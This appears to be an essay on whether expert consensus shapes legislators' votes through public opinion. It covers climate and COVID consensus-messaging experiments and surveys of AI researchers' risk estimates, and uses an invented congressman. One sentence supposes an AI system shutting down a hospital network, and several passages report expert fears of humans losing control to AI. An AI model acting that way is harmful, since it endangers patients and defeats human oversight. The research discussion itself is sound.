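# How expert consensus reaches roll-call votes through public opinion, and what this route could do for AI risk

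## How expert agreement could reach a legislator's vote through the voters

An expert consensus is agreement among a large majority of qualified specialists on a claim, such as the claim that human activity is warming the climate. It has no binding force, so it can change what a legislature does only by changing what particular people think or want. It might do this through the electorate, if voters learn what the experts think, some of them come to want a different policy, and politicians who depend on their votes act on that change. This route ends at the roll-call vote, in which the clerk records each legislator's position by name. Political scientists have studied parts of the route since the 1960s, mostly in the United States.

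Experts also advise legislators directly by testifying at hearings, briefing staff and writing reports. This advice can change a legislator's vote without any voter hearing of it, so its success would not be evidence that the route through voters works.

### The four links

The route through voters has four links:

1. People learn that experts agree.
2. Their beliefs change, and with them their policy preferences.
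3. Legislators perceive the change, or fear its effect at the next election.
4. Recorded votes change, because sitting members switch sides or because new members take their seats.

Dale Hodge, an invented member of the US House of Representatives, plans to vote against an invented bill that would require outside safety tests before a company releases its most capable AI models. His district has 300,000 voters, and 60 percent of them favor the bill. Then a survey comes out in which nine in ten AI researchers say they want such tests.

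Few of Hodge's voters will read the survey. The rest will hear about it through the news, if at all, and there the researchers will compete with other voices. In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, a study of network television news, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey treated experts as one source of influence alongside commentators, presidents and interest groups. If four in ten of Hodge's voters hear about the survey, and support for the bill rises by 10 percentage points among them, support across the district rises by 4 points, to 64 percent. Some people who hear the news and believe it will still oppose the bill, because they think the tests would cost too much or do not trust the government to run them.

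Hodge then has to notice what his voters think, but he probably has no poll of his own district on this bill and may rely on phone calls, letters and what lobbyists tell him. Researchers can check how well politicians read their voters by asking them to guess voters' views. A Swiss study, *Do interest groups bias MPs' perception of party voters' preferences?*, asked members of parliament to estimate where their party's voters stood on 18 policy statements and compared the estimates with a population survey.

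*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson 1995) distinguishes two ways the last link, from public opinion to legislators' votes, can work. In anticipation, a sitting legislator changes his vote because he expects voters to reward or punish him. Hodge hears that opinion in his district is shifting, considers the November election and votes yes. In replacement, policy changes because elections put different people in office. Hodge votes no and loses his seat, and his successor votes yes when the bill comes back.

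Replacement can work even if Hodge misreads his district until election night, but it is slow, and the bill may be dead by then. It can also change the vote without the expert survey playing any part, as when Hodge loses over grocery prices and his successor favors safety tests because her party does. Anticipation is harder to see in election returns, because a legislator who anticipates well gives voters no reason to punish him. Finding that few incumbents lose over an issue therefore does not show that the issue did not affect how incumbents voted.

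Many bills never reach a recorded vote, the last step in this route. Party leaders may keep a bill off the floor, or the chamber may pass it by voice vote, in which members call out together and no one records how each member voted.

### Congruence and responsiveness

Researchers use two different yardsticks for whether legislators do what the public wants, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Congruence means that policy, or a legislator's vote, matches what the majority wants at a given time. Responsiveness is the extent to which policy or votes change when opinion changes. In Hodge's district:

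- **Congruence:** 64 percent of his voters favor the bill. If he votes yes his vote is congruent, and if he votes no it is not.
- **Responsiveness:** if every 10 extra points of support make a yes vote 5 points more likely, responsiveness is 0.5. The 4 points gained from the expert survey then make a yes vote 2 points more likely.

The second figure is a slope. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, writes it as the coefficient β in the equation

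vote = α + β × opinion + e,

where α is a constant and e stands for everything else that affects the vote. A researcher can estimate β by following opinion and votes over time, or by comparing many districts at a single moment. The word "responsiveness" suggests the former, but a good deal of research does the latter, and then nothing in the data has actually responded to anything. The slope only records that districts with more support have legislators who vote yes more often.

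High responsiveness does not imply high congruence. Matsusaka illustrates this with two groups of citizens who both start with a minimum wage of $11. The first group wants $10 and then $11. Its government ignores the change, yet the wage now matches what its citizens want. The second group wants $8 and then $9, and its government raises the wage to $12. That government has moved dollar for dollar with opinion, but the wage is still $3 higher than its citizens want.

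The route from experts to votes depends on responsiveness, and congruence can mislead. A majority of Hodge's voters favored the bill both before and after the experts' survey, so by the standard of congruence he should have voted yes all along. If he was willing to defy 60 percent of his district, it is unclear why 64 percent would worry him.

Both measures have a practical difficulty. Pollsters usually ask about a law in general terms, and answers can shift a good deal with the wording, whereas a legislator votes on one particular text. Matsusaka avoids this problem by using state laws that opponents later forced to a referendum, so that legislators and their constituents voted on the same law. But this limits the study to a small and unusual set of 33 laws in ten states, and the referendum campaigns may have changed people's minds after the legislators voted.

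### Preference and salience

A preference is the side a person takes. Salience is how much weight the issue has in that person's attention or vote. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the bill's supporters would desert Hodge if he voted no, and that 4 in 100 of its opponents would desert him if he voted yes. With support at 60 percent:

- **A no vote** costs him 1 percent of 180,000 supporters, or 1,800 votes.
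- **A yes vote** costs him 4 percent of 120,000 opponents, or 4,800 votes.

Hodge is safer opposing the bill even though a clear majority wants it. If the expert survey raised support to 64 percent and nothing else changed, he would lose 1,920 votes by voting no and 4,320 by voting yes, so he would still have no reason to change his vote. If support instead stayed at 60 percent but the share of supporters ready to desert him rose from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, he would lose 5,400 votes by voting no, and voting yes would become safer. A poll that measured only support for the bill would show no change, because nobody would have switched sides.

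The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. News of expert agreement could win new supporters for a policy or make existing supporters care more about it. Where a majority already supports the policy, making supporters care more may gain it more votes in the legislature.

### Reading an effect size

Studies of persuasion often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. If people rate a policy from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, a message that raises the average from 50 to 52.5 has a d of 0.1.

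How many people a given d turns into supporters depends on where opinion starts. If attitudes follow a bell curve and people above some cutoff count as supporters, then starting from 50 percent support, a d of 0.1 raises support by about 4 percentage points and a d of 0.5 by about 19. Starting from 90 percent, a d of 0.1 adds less than 2 points, because few people are left near the cutoff. On the same assumption, the 10-point rise among those of Hodge's voters who heard about the survey corresponds to a d of a little under 0.3. Averaged over the whole district, including the six in ten who heard nothing, the d is about 0.1. An experiment in which every participant reads the message measures something close to the larger figure, but the smaller one is more relevant to an election because it covers the whole district.

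### Why a correlation does not prove the chain

If members from districts with more support for the bill vote yes more often, the chain may be working, but the same pattern would also be expected in several situations where it is not. In *Democratic Responsiveness?*, Page (1994) addressed the general problem by asking how much of the relationship between opinion and policy is causal rather than spurious, and how much of the causal part runs from opinion to policy rather than from policy to opinion.

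Influence may instead run from politicians to voters. The leader of Hodge's party endorses safety tests, voters loyal to the party adopt the position, and Hodge votes with his leader. Political scientists call the endorsement an elite cue, a signal from a prominent figure that voters use to form an opinion. Hodge's vote now matches his voters' views, though they had no influence on it. *Who Leads?*, a study of which issues members of Congress and citizens discuss, therefore treats a correlation between the two groups' attention to issues as necessary for responsiveness and also examines which group moves first. Reverse causation can also hide a real effect. If people want less of a policy once they have some of it, support falls just after the legislature acts, and a researcher who compares opinion and policy at that point may see no relationship or a negative one.

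A single event can change the views of voters and legislators at the same time. If an AI system shut down a hospital network, for example, both groups could watch the same coverage and reach the same conclusion. Polls would show the change within days, while a bill would take months, so legislators would appear to be following the public. Experts can produce the same pattern by advising legislators directly. If researchers persuade a legislator at a hearing in the week that their survey makes the news, the legislator's vote and the district's opinion will move together, but the district's opinion may have had no effect on the vote. Direct advice is the most difficult rival explanation to deal with here, because an expert consensus strong enough to reach the public has usually reached legislators too.

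Organized groups may want what the public wants. Suppose the insurance industry favors safety tests and lobbies Hodge hard for them. The public gets the bill it wants, but would have got it even if it hadn't wanted it. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page call citizens in this position "coincidental beneficiaries", in a passage quoted in Pepinsky's *You Don't Come into My Journal, Drop a Causal Inference Challenge* (2014). Enns and Wlezien argue more generally in *Group Opinion and the Study of Representation* that when groups have identical preferences, a policymaker who serves one of them serves all of them, so one cannot tell from the match between policy and opinion whom he was following.

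However, groups can be part of this route rather than a rival explanation. Enns and Wlezien note that they mobilize the public, as well as supply information to policymakers and help fund campaigns. An organization that shows the experts' survey to Hodge's voters and then tells Hodge how many of them called provides two of the four links itself.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Survey experiments are the best available test of whether learning about expert agreement changes minds. Researchers show a message to people chosen at random and compare their answers with those of people who did not see it. Because chance decided who saw the message, any difference beyond sampling error must come from it. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* tests the theory that learning of expert agreement leads to changes in people's own beliefs and then in their support for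 action. It uses an experiment because earlier evidence came mostly from surveys taken at one point in time, in which people who think scientists agree may differ from others in party, schooling and much else. But participants in an experiment read what the researcher gives them, often with no opposing message and no weeks in which to forget it, and no legislator is watching how they respond.

Time-series studies track opinion and policy over years or decades. They often measure opinion by public mood, an index built from many survey questions about how much government activity the public wants overall. If policy regularly changes after opinion does, and opinion does not change in the same direction after policy does, the claim that politicians simply lead the public is hard to defend. But an outside event could still have caused both changes, affecting opinion sooner than policy. A series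 for the whole country also has few independent observations, and researchers can't tell from an index of many issues whether a change of opinion on one of them would have changed a vote.

To compare issues, researchers collect survey questions on hundreds of proposals and ask whether the popular ones became law more often. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) defines responsiveness as such studies usually do, as the association between public support for a policy and the likelihood of its adoption. Because the comparison covers so many issues, no single famous vote can drive the result. But if rich and poor, or the public and the lobbies, mostly want the same things, it is hard to tell whose preferences influenced policy. Researchers can keep only the issues on which groups disagree, but Enns argues that this can produce Simpson's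 paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a data set disappears or reverses once the parts are combined. Comparisons of legislators voting on a single bill avoid some of these problems but are confounded by party, since a district that favors the bill has often elected a member of the party that favors it.

Field experiments on legislators use random assignment to test the step from public opinion to votes. Researchers send a randomly chosen group of members an accurate report of what their constituents think about a pending bill, then compare that group's recorded votes with those of the other members. A difference shows that knowing constituents' opinions can change a vote, and shows it more clearly than any of the other designs can. It does not show that legislators would have learned those opinions on their own, or that experts influenced them. A null result is ambiguous,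 because the members may not care what their voters want or may already have known it.

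## Telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree

Most tests of the first two links, from expert agreement to policy preferences, concern climate change. At least 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, but the public tends to guess a much lower figure. The average guess in one national US sample was 67 percent. Since 2015, psychologists have repeatedly run much the same experiment to see what happens when they correct the guess.

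### The gateway belief model

The best-known theory of what should happen is the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and three colleagues set out in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. It has four steps:

1. A person reads that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and raises her estimate of how many agree.
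2. She takes agreement among experts as a sign that they are right, and becomes surer that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause.
3. She worries more, partly because she now believes these things more firmly.
4. She becomes more inclined to think that people should do something about it.

Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because, in the theory, the message affects everything else only through it. The effect should shrink at every step. The message is about what scientists have concluded and doesn't mention policy, so readers have to get from the science to the policy on their own.

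In the 2015 experiment, 1,104 Americans gave their views on scales from 0 to 100 at the start and end of an online survey. The message came in between, in several versions that included a plain sentence, a pie chart and metaphors. Across the sample, the average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67 to 80, worry about climate change from 63 to 67, and support for action from 75 to 77.

Some of that rise could come from answering the same questions twice. The researchers' statistical model of the changes gives a better estimate of the message's own effect. The message raised estimates of agreement by 12.8 points. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it and 0.07 points more worry. Each extra point of worry went with 0.19 points more support for action, and each extra point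 of either belief went with 0.08 points more. Multiplying these numbers along each path from the message to support, then adding the results, gives a gain of about half a point out of 100.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the test on 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message. To hide the test's purpose, the researchers also asked about drunk-driving rules and the Apple Watch, and told participants, falsely, that they would see a statement picked at random from a large database. The message group always saw the 97 percent sentence, while the control group sorted words. Everyone then answered a few questions about a Star Wars film before answering the climate questions again.

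People who read the 97 percent message raised their estimate of agreement by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in the control group, which read no message about scientists. On 7-point scales, their belief that humans cause global warming rose by 0.27 (0.07 in the control group), their worry by 0.28 (0.18) and their support for action by 0.11 (0.03). Worry rose surprisingly far in the control group, almost two-thirds as much as among people who read the message. Without a control group, researchers would have credited the message with the whole 0.28 rise in worry.

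The published effect sizes (d) range from 0.88 for perceived agreement to 0.09 for support for action. They are larger than they would be if calculated as in most experiments, because the researchers divided by the spread of the changes in people's answers, which is narrower than the spread of the answers themselves. Dividing by the spread of the answers gives about 0.73 for perceived agreement and about 0.05 for support for action.

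### The same message in 27 countries

Nearly all of the early experiments took place in the US and a few other rich democracies. In 2024 *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* extended them to 10,527 people on six continents, whom the researchers recruited mostly through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts. Chance divided these people into three groups:

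- One group read the classic message: "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening."
- Another read the same sentence and then an addition, that 88 percent of climate scientists agree that climate change constitutes a crisis.
- The control group read that 97 percent of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

The statement about dentists gave the control group a number to read too. Otherwise, people in the message groups might have given higher estimates simply because they had just read "97%".

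The classic message raised perceived agreement among scientists (d = 0.47). It had much smaller effects on the belief that humans cause climate change (0.10), the belief that it is happening (0.06), worry (0.05) and the view that society should do more to reduce it (0.02). The researchers concluded that there was weak evidence against any direct effect on support for action. The sentence about a crisis added nothing to belief, worry or support, but it made people more confident about what scientists think. Participants had already guessed, on average, that 84 percent of climate scientists see a crisis, so they had little to learn from the true figure.

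The message moved people most when they had not seen it before or when their first guess was low. The researchers had predicted that it would work better on people who trust climate scientists, but they found the opposite. People on the political right also moved slightly more than people on the left, although the evidence of this is weak for the classic message. Both results seem to come from differences in people's first guesses. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning person both start at 75 percent, the left-leaning person is likely to move further, but people on the right start lower on average and so have more room to move.

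The sample gives two reasons for caution. Participants were 34 years old on average, and two-thirds had a university degree. Their average initial estimate of the consensus was also already 85 percent, and 88 percent among the Americans, far above the 67 percent in the 2019 US sample. These high starting estimates probably explain why the effect on perceived agreement was smaller than in that sample, and they may have reduced the later effects too.

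### What the effects are worth in percentage points

The table uses the bell-curve assumption from the previous section to convert each d into the percentage points a belief would gain if half the public held it at the start. The US figures use the spread of people's answers, so the two experiments are roughly comparable.

| Outcome | Van der Linden and colleagues (US): d | Points gained from 50% | 27-country test, classic message: d | Points gained from 50% |
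|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.73 | 27 | 0.47 | 18 |
| Climate change is happening | 0.07 | 3 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Humans cause it | 0.12 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Support for action | 0.05 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |

When put on the same scale, the two experiments give fairly similar results for every outcome after perceived agreement. The American experiment found a significant effect on policy support and the 27-country experiment did not. But the 27-country confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point of support to a gain of about 3, and the American estimate of 2 points lies inside it. Reading the message once probably raises support for a policy by 0 to 3 points, and the best guess is 1 or 2.

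Even this estimate may be too high. General support for climate action starts above 50 percent, where a given effect size (d) adds fewer supporters than it would at 50 percent. In the 2019 sample, the average answer was already 5.5 out of 7, where 4 means doing the same amount as now. The question was also easy to agree with, since it asked whether people should do more to reduce climate change and didn't mention a law or a cost.

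The 27-country test cites two meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies and show a similar pattern. One, from 2022, covered 43 experiments on consensus messages about climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. It estimated that a single message raises perceived agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12, or by 21 and 5 points from a starting level of 50 percent. The other covered many kinds of climate messages and found no effect on support for public action.

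### Newer tests, and how long the effect lasts

The best recent evidence comes from a megastudy, which tests many messages at once against a shared control group. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted their plan in advance, so a disappointing result could not have prevented publication. Unusually, the team includes both van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach and Hart and Nisbet, who had earlier written about climate messages that backfire. Six of the ten messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. None increased donations to environmental causes.

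In a summary under the same title, ScienceUpFirst, an initiative against misinformation, reports that the most successful message stated the scientific consensus and also warned readers about fake debates that undermine it. Because the message did both, its success doesn't show how much the 97 percent figure contributed on its own.

Results from single countries need more care, because comparing many messages in many countries will produce some large differences by chance. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reported on an earlier, international megastudy, in which emphasizing the consensus raised support for climate policy by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. The 27-country test found evidence that the effect on support does not differ between countries, although the researchers say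 they can't be definite about this. A preregistered replication in China, *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), found that people who felt less affected by global warming changed their estimates of scientific agreement more. This fits the general pattern that the message influences people who have thought less about the subject.

There is much less evidence on whether the effects last. The paper on the 27-country test cites earlier work in which people's estimates of scientific agreement were still higher days and weeks after they read the message. But those estimates, which change more than any other outcome, matter least to a legislator. An effect on support that begins at 1 or 2 points would be very hard to detect after even modest fading, and none of the large climate experiments described here followed support over months. Van der Linden and colleagues called in 2019 for studies of how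 the effect decays. The *Gateway Belief Model* page of van der Linden's group, the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab, lists field experiments and longitudinal studies among the work the group would like to do next.

Repeating the message is the obvious remedy for forgetting. It should have diminishing returns, though, because people who already know the figure move least.

### Does the chain work as the model claims?

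The study randomly assigned who read the message, but not whose beliefs changed or whose worry rose. If some readers tend to go along with whatever a survey tells them, their estimate of agreement, their worry and their support will all rise together, and a statistical model will find that each predicts the next even if none of them causes the next. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge this and write that establishing the later steps would require separate experiments that change the intermediate beliefs independently.

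Whether support rose at all matters much more for a legislator's vote than which path the effect took, and the original experiment gave only weak evidence that it rose. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalyzed its data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017). He found that people who saw a message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action, and that the 2015 paper had not reported this.

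Defenders of the model reply that an indirect effect can be real even when the total effect is too small to detect, and that the 2015 experiment had unequal groups, which made small effects harder to find. The message did have a significant effect on support in the 2019 experiment, which was done partly to answer this criticism and had about 3,150 people in each group. I think the defenders are right that the message has an effect, but Kahan is right that its effect on support for action is very small.

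 The two positions are compatible, since a gain of 1 or 2 points is both real and easy to miss.

### Resistance, irritation and rival messages

Kahan also doubted that the message could work on people who have a stake in rejecting it. A conservative whose friends all doubt climate change may have more to lose by disagreeing with them than by being wrong about the climate, and so may look for reasons to dismiss the scientists. If many people reason this way, telling everyone about the consensus should push liberals and conservatives further apart.

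The large experiments did not find this. In the US in 2019, conservatives initially estimated the consensus at 62 percent on average and liberals at 76 percent, and conservatives revised their estimates more. Van der Linden and colleagues mention an exception but regard true polarization as rare. They suggest that conservatives can accept a fact about what scientists think without giving up anything that matters to their identity. This is plausible, but it may also explain why the message has so little effect beyond these estimates. Conservatives' larger revision did not reliably produce a larger change in their own beliefs, worry or support. People can accept that scientists agree and still think that the scientists are wrong, or that the government should stay out of it.

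Another worry is reactance, the irritation people feel when they sense someone pushing them toward a view. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski reported in 2019 that a consensus message reduced support for climate policy by causing this irritation. Rode and colleagues (2022) point out that this was an indirect effect, and that the message's total effect on policy support remained unknown. The objection therefore has the same weakness as the theory it attacks, which is that it relies on an indirect effect. Some readers may well be annoyed, but in the large experiments the average effect on support is close to zero or slightly positive, so annoyance does not outweigh any persuasion.

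Dropout in the 27-country test offers a further check, because irritated people can close the survey. Of those who left right after reading their statement, 267 had seen the classic message, 296 the longer one and 368 the sentence about dentists. If the climate messages were driving people away, the fewest people should have left after the sentence about dentists.

Rival messages are a more serious problem. Van der Linden and colleagues cite experiments in which misinformation, or news coverage that gives both sides equal time, cancels the effect of the consensus message. In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz warned that views on global warming would change if the public came to believe the science was settled, so he advised his side to keep scientific uncertainty at the center of the debate. Kahan objects that scientists have publicized their agreement for decades and little has happened.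 Defenders of the message reply that organized misinformation held it back, and that since 2010 Americans have become more aware of the consensus and more likely to accept that humans cause climate change. However, voters were also hearing from party leaders over those years.

Finally, these experiments ensure that participants see the message. Participants in the 27-country test gave their own estimate before they saw the true figure, which makes the message more effective by showing people how far off they were. The researchers also excluded 1,032 people who failed an attention check. A campaign can't make people give an estimate first or exclude those who aren't paying attention. If it reached only four in ten voters, a gain of 1 or 2 points among them would average 0.4 to 0.8 points across the electorate. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* acknowledges that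 a controlled experiment may overstate the real-world effect, but also notes that a campaign could repeat the message many times and through many trusted people.

### Czech doctors and the COVID-19 vaccine

A medical experiment has changed what people did, which none of the climate experiments above managed. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) first surveyed Czech doctors in February 2021 through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country has to join. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89 percent trusted the approved vaccines and 90 percent had taken one or intended to. A sample of 2,101 adults from the public underestimated both figures, guessing 61 and 57 percent on average, and the most common guess was 50 percent.

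On March 15 the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers. The other half saw nothing about doctors. The researchers kept asking everyone whether they had received a vaccine, in eleven more rounds that ended in late November.

Two weeks after people saw the charts, their estimates of doctors' views were 5 to 6 points higher than the control group's. By July, when every adult could get the vaccine, they were about 4 points more likely to have had at least one dose (3.5 or 4.4, depending on which starting differences between the groups are adjusted for), and the difference lasted until November. Since 70 to 75 percent of the control group had a dose by then, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by 13 to 16 percent.

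People might have lied about being vaccinated to please the researchers, so a separate survey agency asked the same people again. Only two of those who had reported being vaccinated contradicted themselves, one from each group. The researchers also asked for details from official vaccination certificates, and people who had seen the charts were no less able or willing to supply them.

Going from 72 to 76 percent is still a small effect, corresponding to a d of about 0.12. The climate message has an effect of the same size on Americans' belief that humans cause global warming, but the Czech effect showed up in behavior, and months later.

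The content of the messages may explain this. The size of the misperception does not, because Czechs underestimated the consensus among doctors by about 30 points, and Americans in 2019 underestimated that among climate scientists by about the same. The charts showed what doctors were doing about their own health and what they would recommend to their patients, which is very close to advice. The 97 percent figure is about the cause of a problem, so readers have to work out for themselves what to do.

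The action was also different. A vaccine was free, available nearby and of direct benefit to the person who took it, whereas supporting a climate policy achieves nothing unless many others do the same. A vaccination also can't be undone, so somebody who felt reassured in June, got a dose and then forgot the charts would still count as vaccinated in November. But this can't fully explain the result, because most participants became eligible only many weeks after they saw the charts, so the effect must have lasted at least that long. In September and November, the participants who had seen the charts were also about 4 points more likely to want a booster, though people who have had the first doses are more likely to want the next.

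Bauer said in a press release from CERGE-EI (2022), an economics institute in Prague, that the mistaken impression of divided experts is "very likely relevant" to the climate debate. People certainly have that impression of climate scientists, but correcting it has not had comparable results. A closer climate equivalent of the Czech charts would report how many experts favor a particular policy, as the invented survey of AI researchers that reached some of Dale Hodge's voters does. Even so, his voters would have to hold an opinion until election day and weigh it against everything else on the ballot, which is harder than getting a free injection.

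## What AI experts agree on and how the public responds to their warnings

In Dale Hodge's invented district, voters heard that nine in ten AI researchers wanted outside safety tests. Real AI researchers are less united than that. Repeating the climate experiments with AI first requires a statement that most researchers accept and voters don't already believe.

### What AI researchers agree on

The main evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the responses in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10 percent replied, and the team analyzed 1,580 responses after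 excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

| Subject | What the researchers answered |
|---|---|
| AI making false information, such as deepfakes, easier to spread | 83% consider this a substantial or extreme concern |
| Research on AI safety | 72% want more or much more of it |
| Chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 51% put it at 10% or higher |
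| Powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% consider this a substantial or extreme concern |
| Pace of AI development over the next five years | 34% would be most optimistic with a slower pace, 29% with the current one, 34% with a faster one |

Only the first two rows show something close to a consensus, and the first has little to do with extinction. A campaign could truthfully tell voters that 72 percent of the AI researchers surveyed want more safety research, but not that researchers want to slow AI down, because as many would prefer a faster pace as a slower one.

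People quote the extinction figure most, and it is easy to misuse. The sentence "half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction" omits that the question also covered a severe and permanent loss of power. It also sounds like agreement, although the other half of the researchers gave a lower number. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the answers were 1 percent or lower and a quarter were 25 percent or higher. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

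Hanania is right about the probabilities, but people who disagree about a probability can still want the same policy. One reader replied to him that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar responses. The survey partly supports this view. If 72 percent of the researchers want more safety research and only 51 percent put the danger at 10 percent or higher, then at least a fifth want more safety research despite putting the danger below 10 percent.

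Between 2023 and 2024, the median estimate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 percent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

Estimates of timing depend heavily on the question. The researchers' median estimate was 2042 for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls such framing effects substantial and adds that experts have no track record on this kind of prediction.

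Nine in ten invitees did not reply, and people who care about AI safety may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. If the nonrespondents were evenly split on safety research, the true figure would be about 52 percent instead of 72. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics that people underestimate how robust its method is because they misunderstand it. The earlier 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers and also showed broad agreement that safety research should have a higher priority, as Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version.

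### Other expert surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to lead to a catastrophe by 2030. But the definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

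The same experts gave AI developers and governance bodies, including governments, the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. This finding may be more useful to a campaign about legislation than any probability estimate, though it doesn't support any particular bill. The experts agreed much less about which risks matter most. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that only 26.8 percent put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, though this was the most common choice.

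The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a standing panel of experts for forecasts that it can later check against events. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that about half of the variation in these forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence is imminent. An earlier tournament by the same institute produced an estimate of about 3 percent for the chance of human extinction from AI this century, according to IDM. That is well below the AI Impacts median, but the AI Impacts question also covers outcomes in which humans survive but lose power.

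Experts also answer differently when the question doesn't mention extinction. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10 percent and, without contradiction, worry more about deepfakes from day to day. A campaign that quoted only one of these surveys would mislead voters.

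Smaller studies show similar divisions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI professionals, found little consensus on when anyone should build AI that matches humans across most tasks. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed over whether AI could improve itself at an explosive rate.

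Researchers' opinion on the pace of AI development may have changed since 2024. In a survey of 103 researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026, almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping it. Both figures may come from the same survey, with the larger one including people who would stop development. The Cybernews sample may not have been random, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

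### Signatures and public warnings

The best-known statement of agreement among AI experts is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls reducing that risk a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could consistently sign it. The signatures show that many prominent people think the risk deserves priority, but not what share of the field agrees, since nobody knows how many others declined to sign or never saw the statement.

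Individual warnings became much more prominent in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another well-known researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Palisade Research, a nonprofit, then published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more.

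These people have seen systems that most academics have not, and the AI Impacts team thinks its own sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies. But the warnings come from people who chose to speak. Palisade says it found its interviewees through personal contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented among them, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

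Who chooses to answer a survey can change its results a great deal. At a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, researchers asked the audience almost the same extinction question that AI Impacts had asked AI researchers in 2023. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, three times that of the AI researchers. The audience weren't experts, and the wording differed slightly, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives self-selection as one likely reason for the gap.

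### An honest message could reassure people

The climate message tells people that scientists agree more than they had thought. It isn't clear whether a similar message about AI would raise or lower concern, because many people already sound more frightened than the typical researcher. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Portfolio also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

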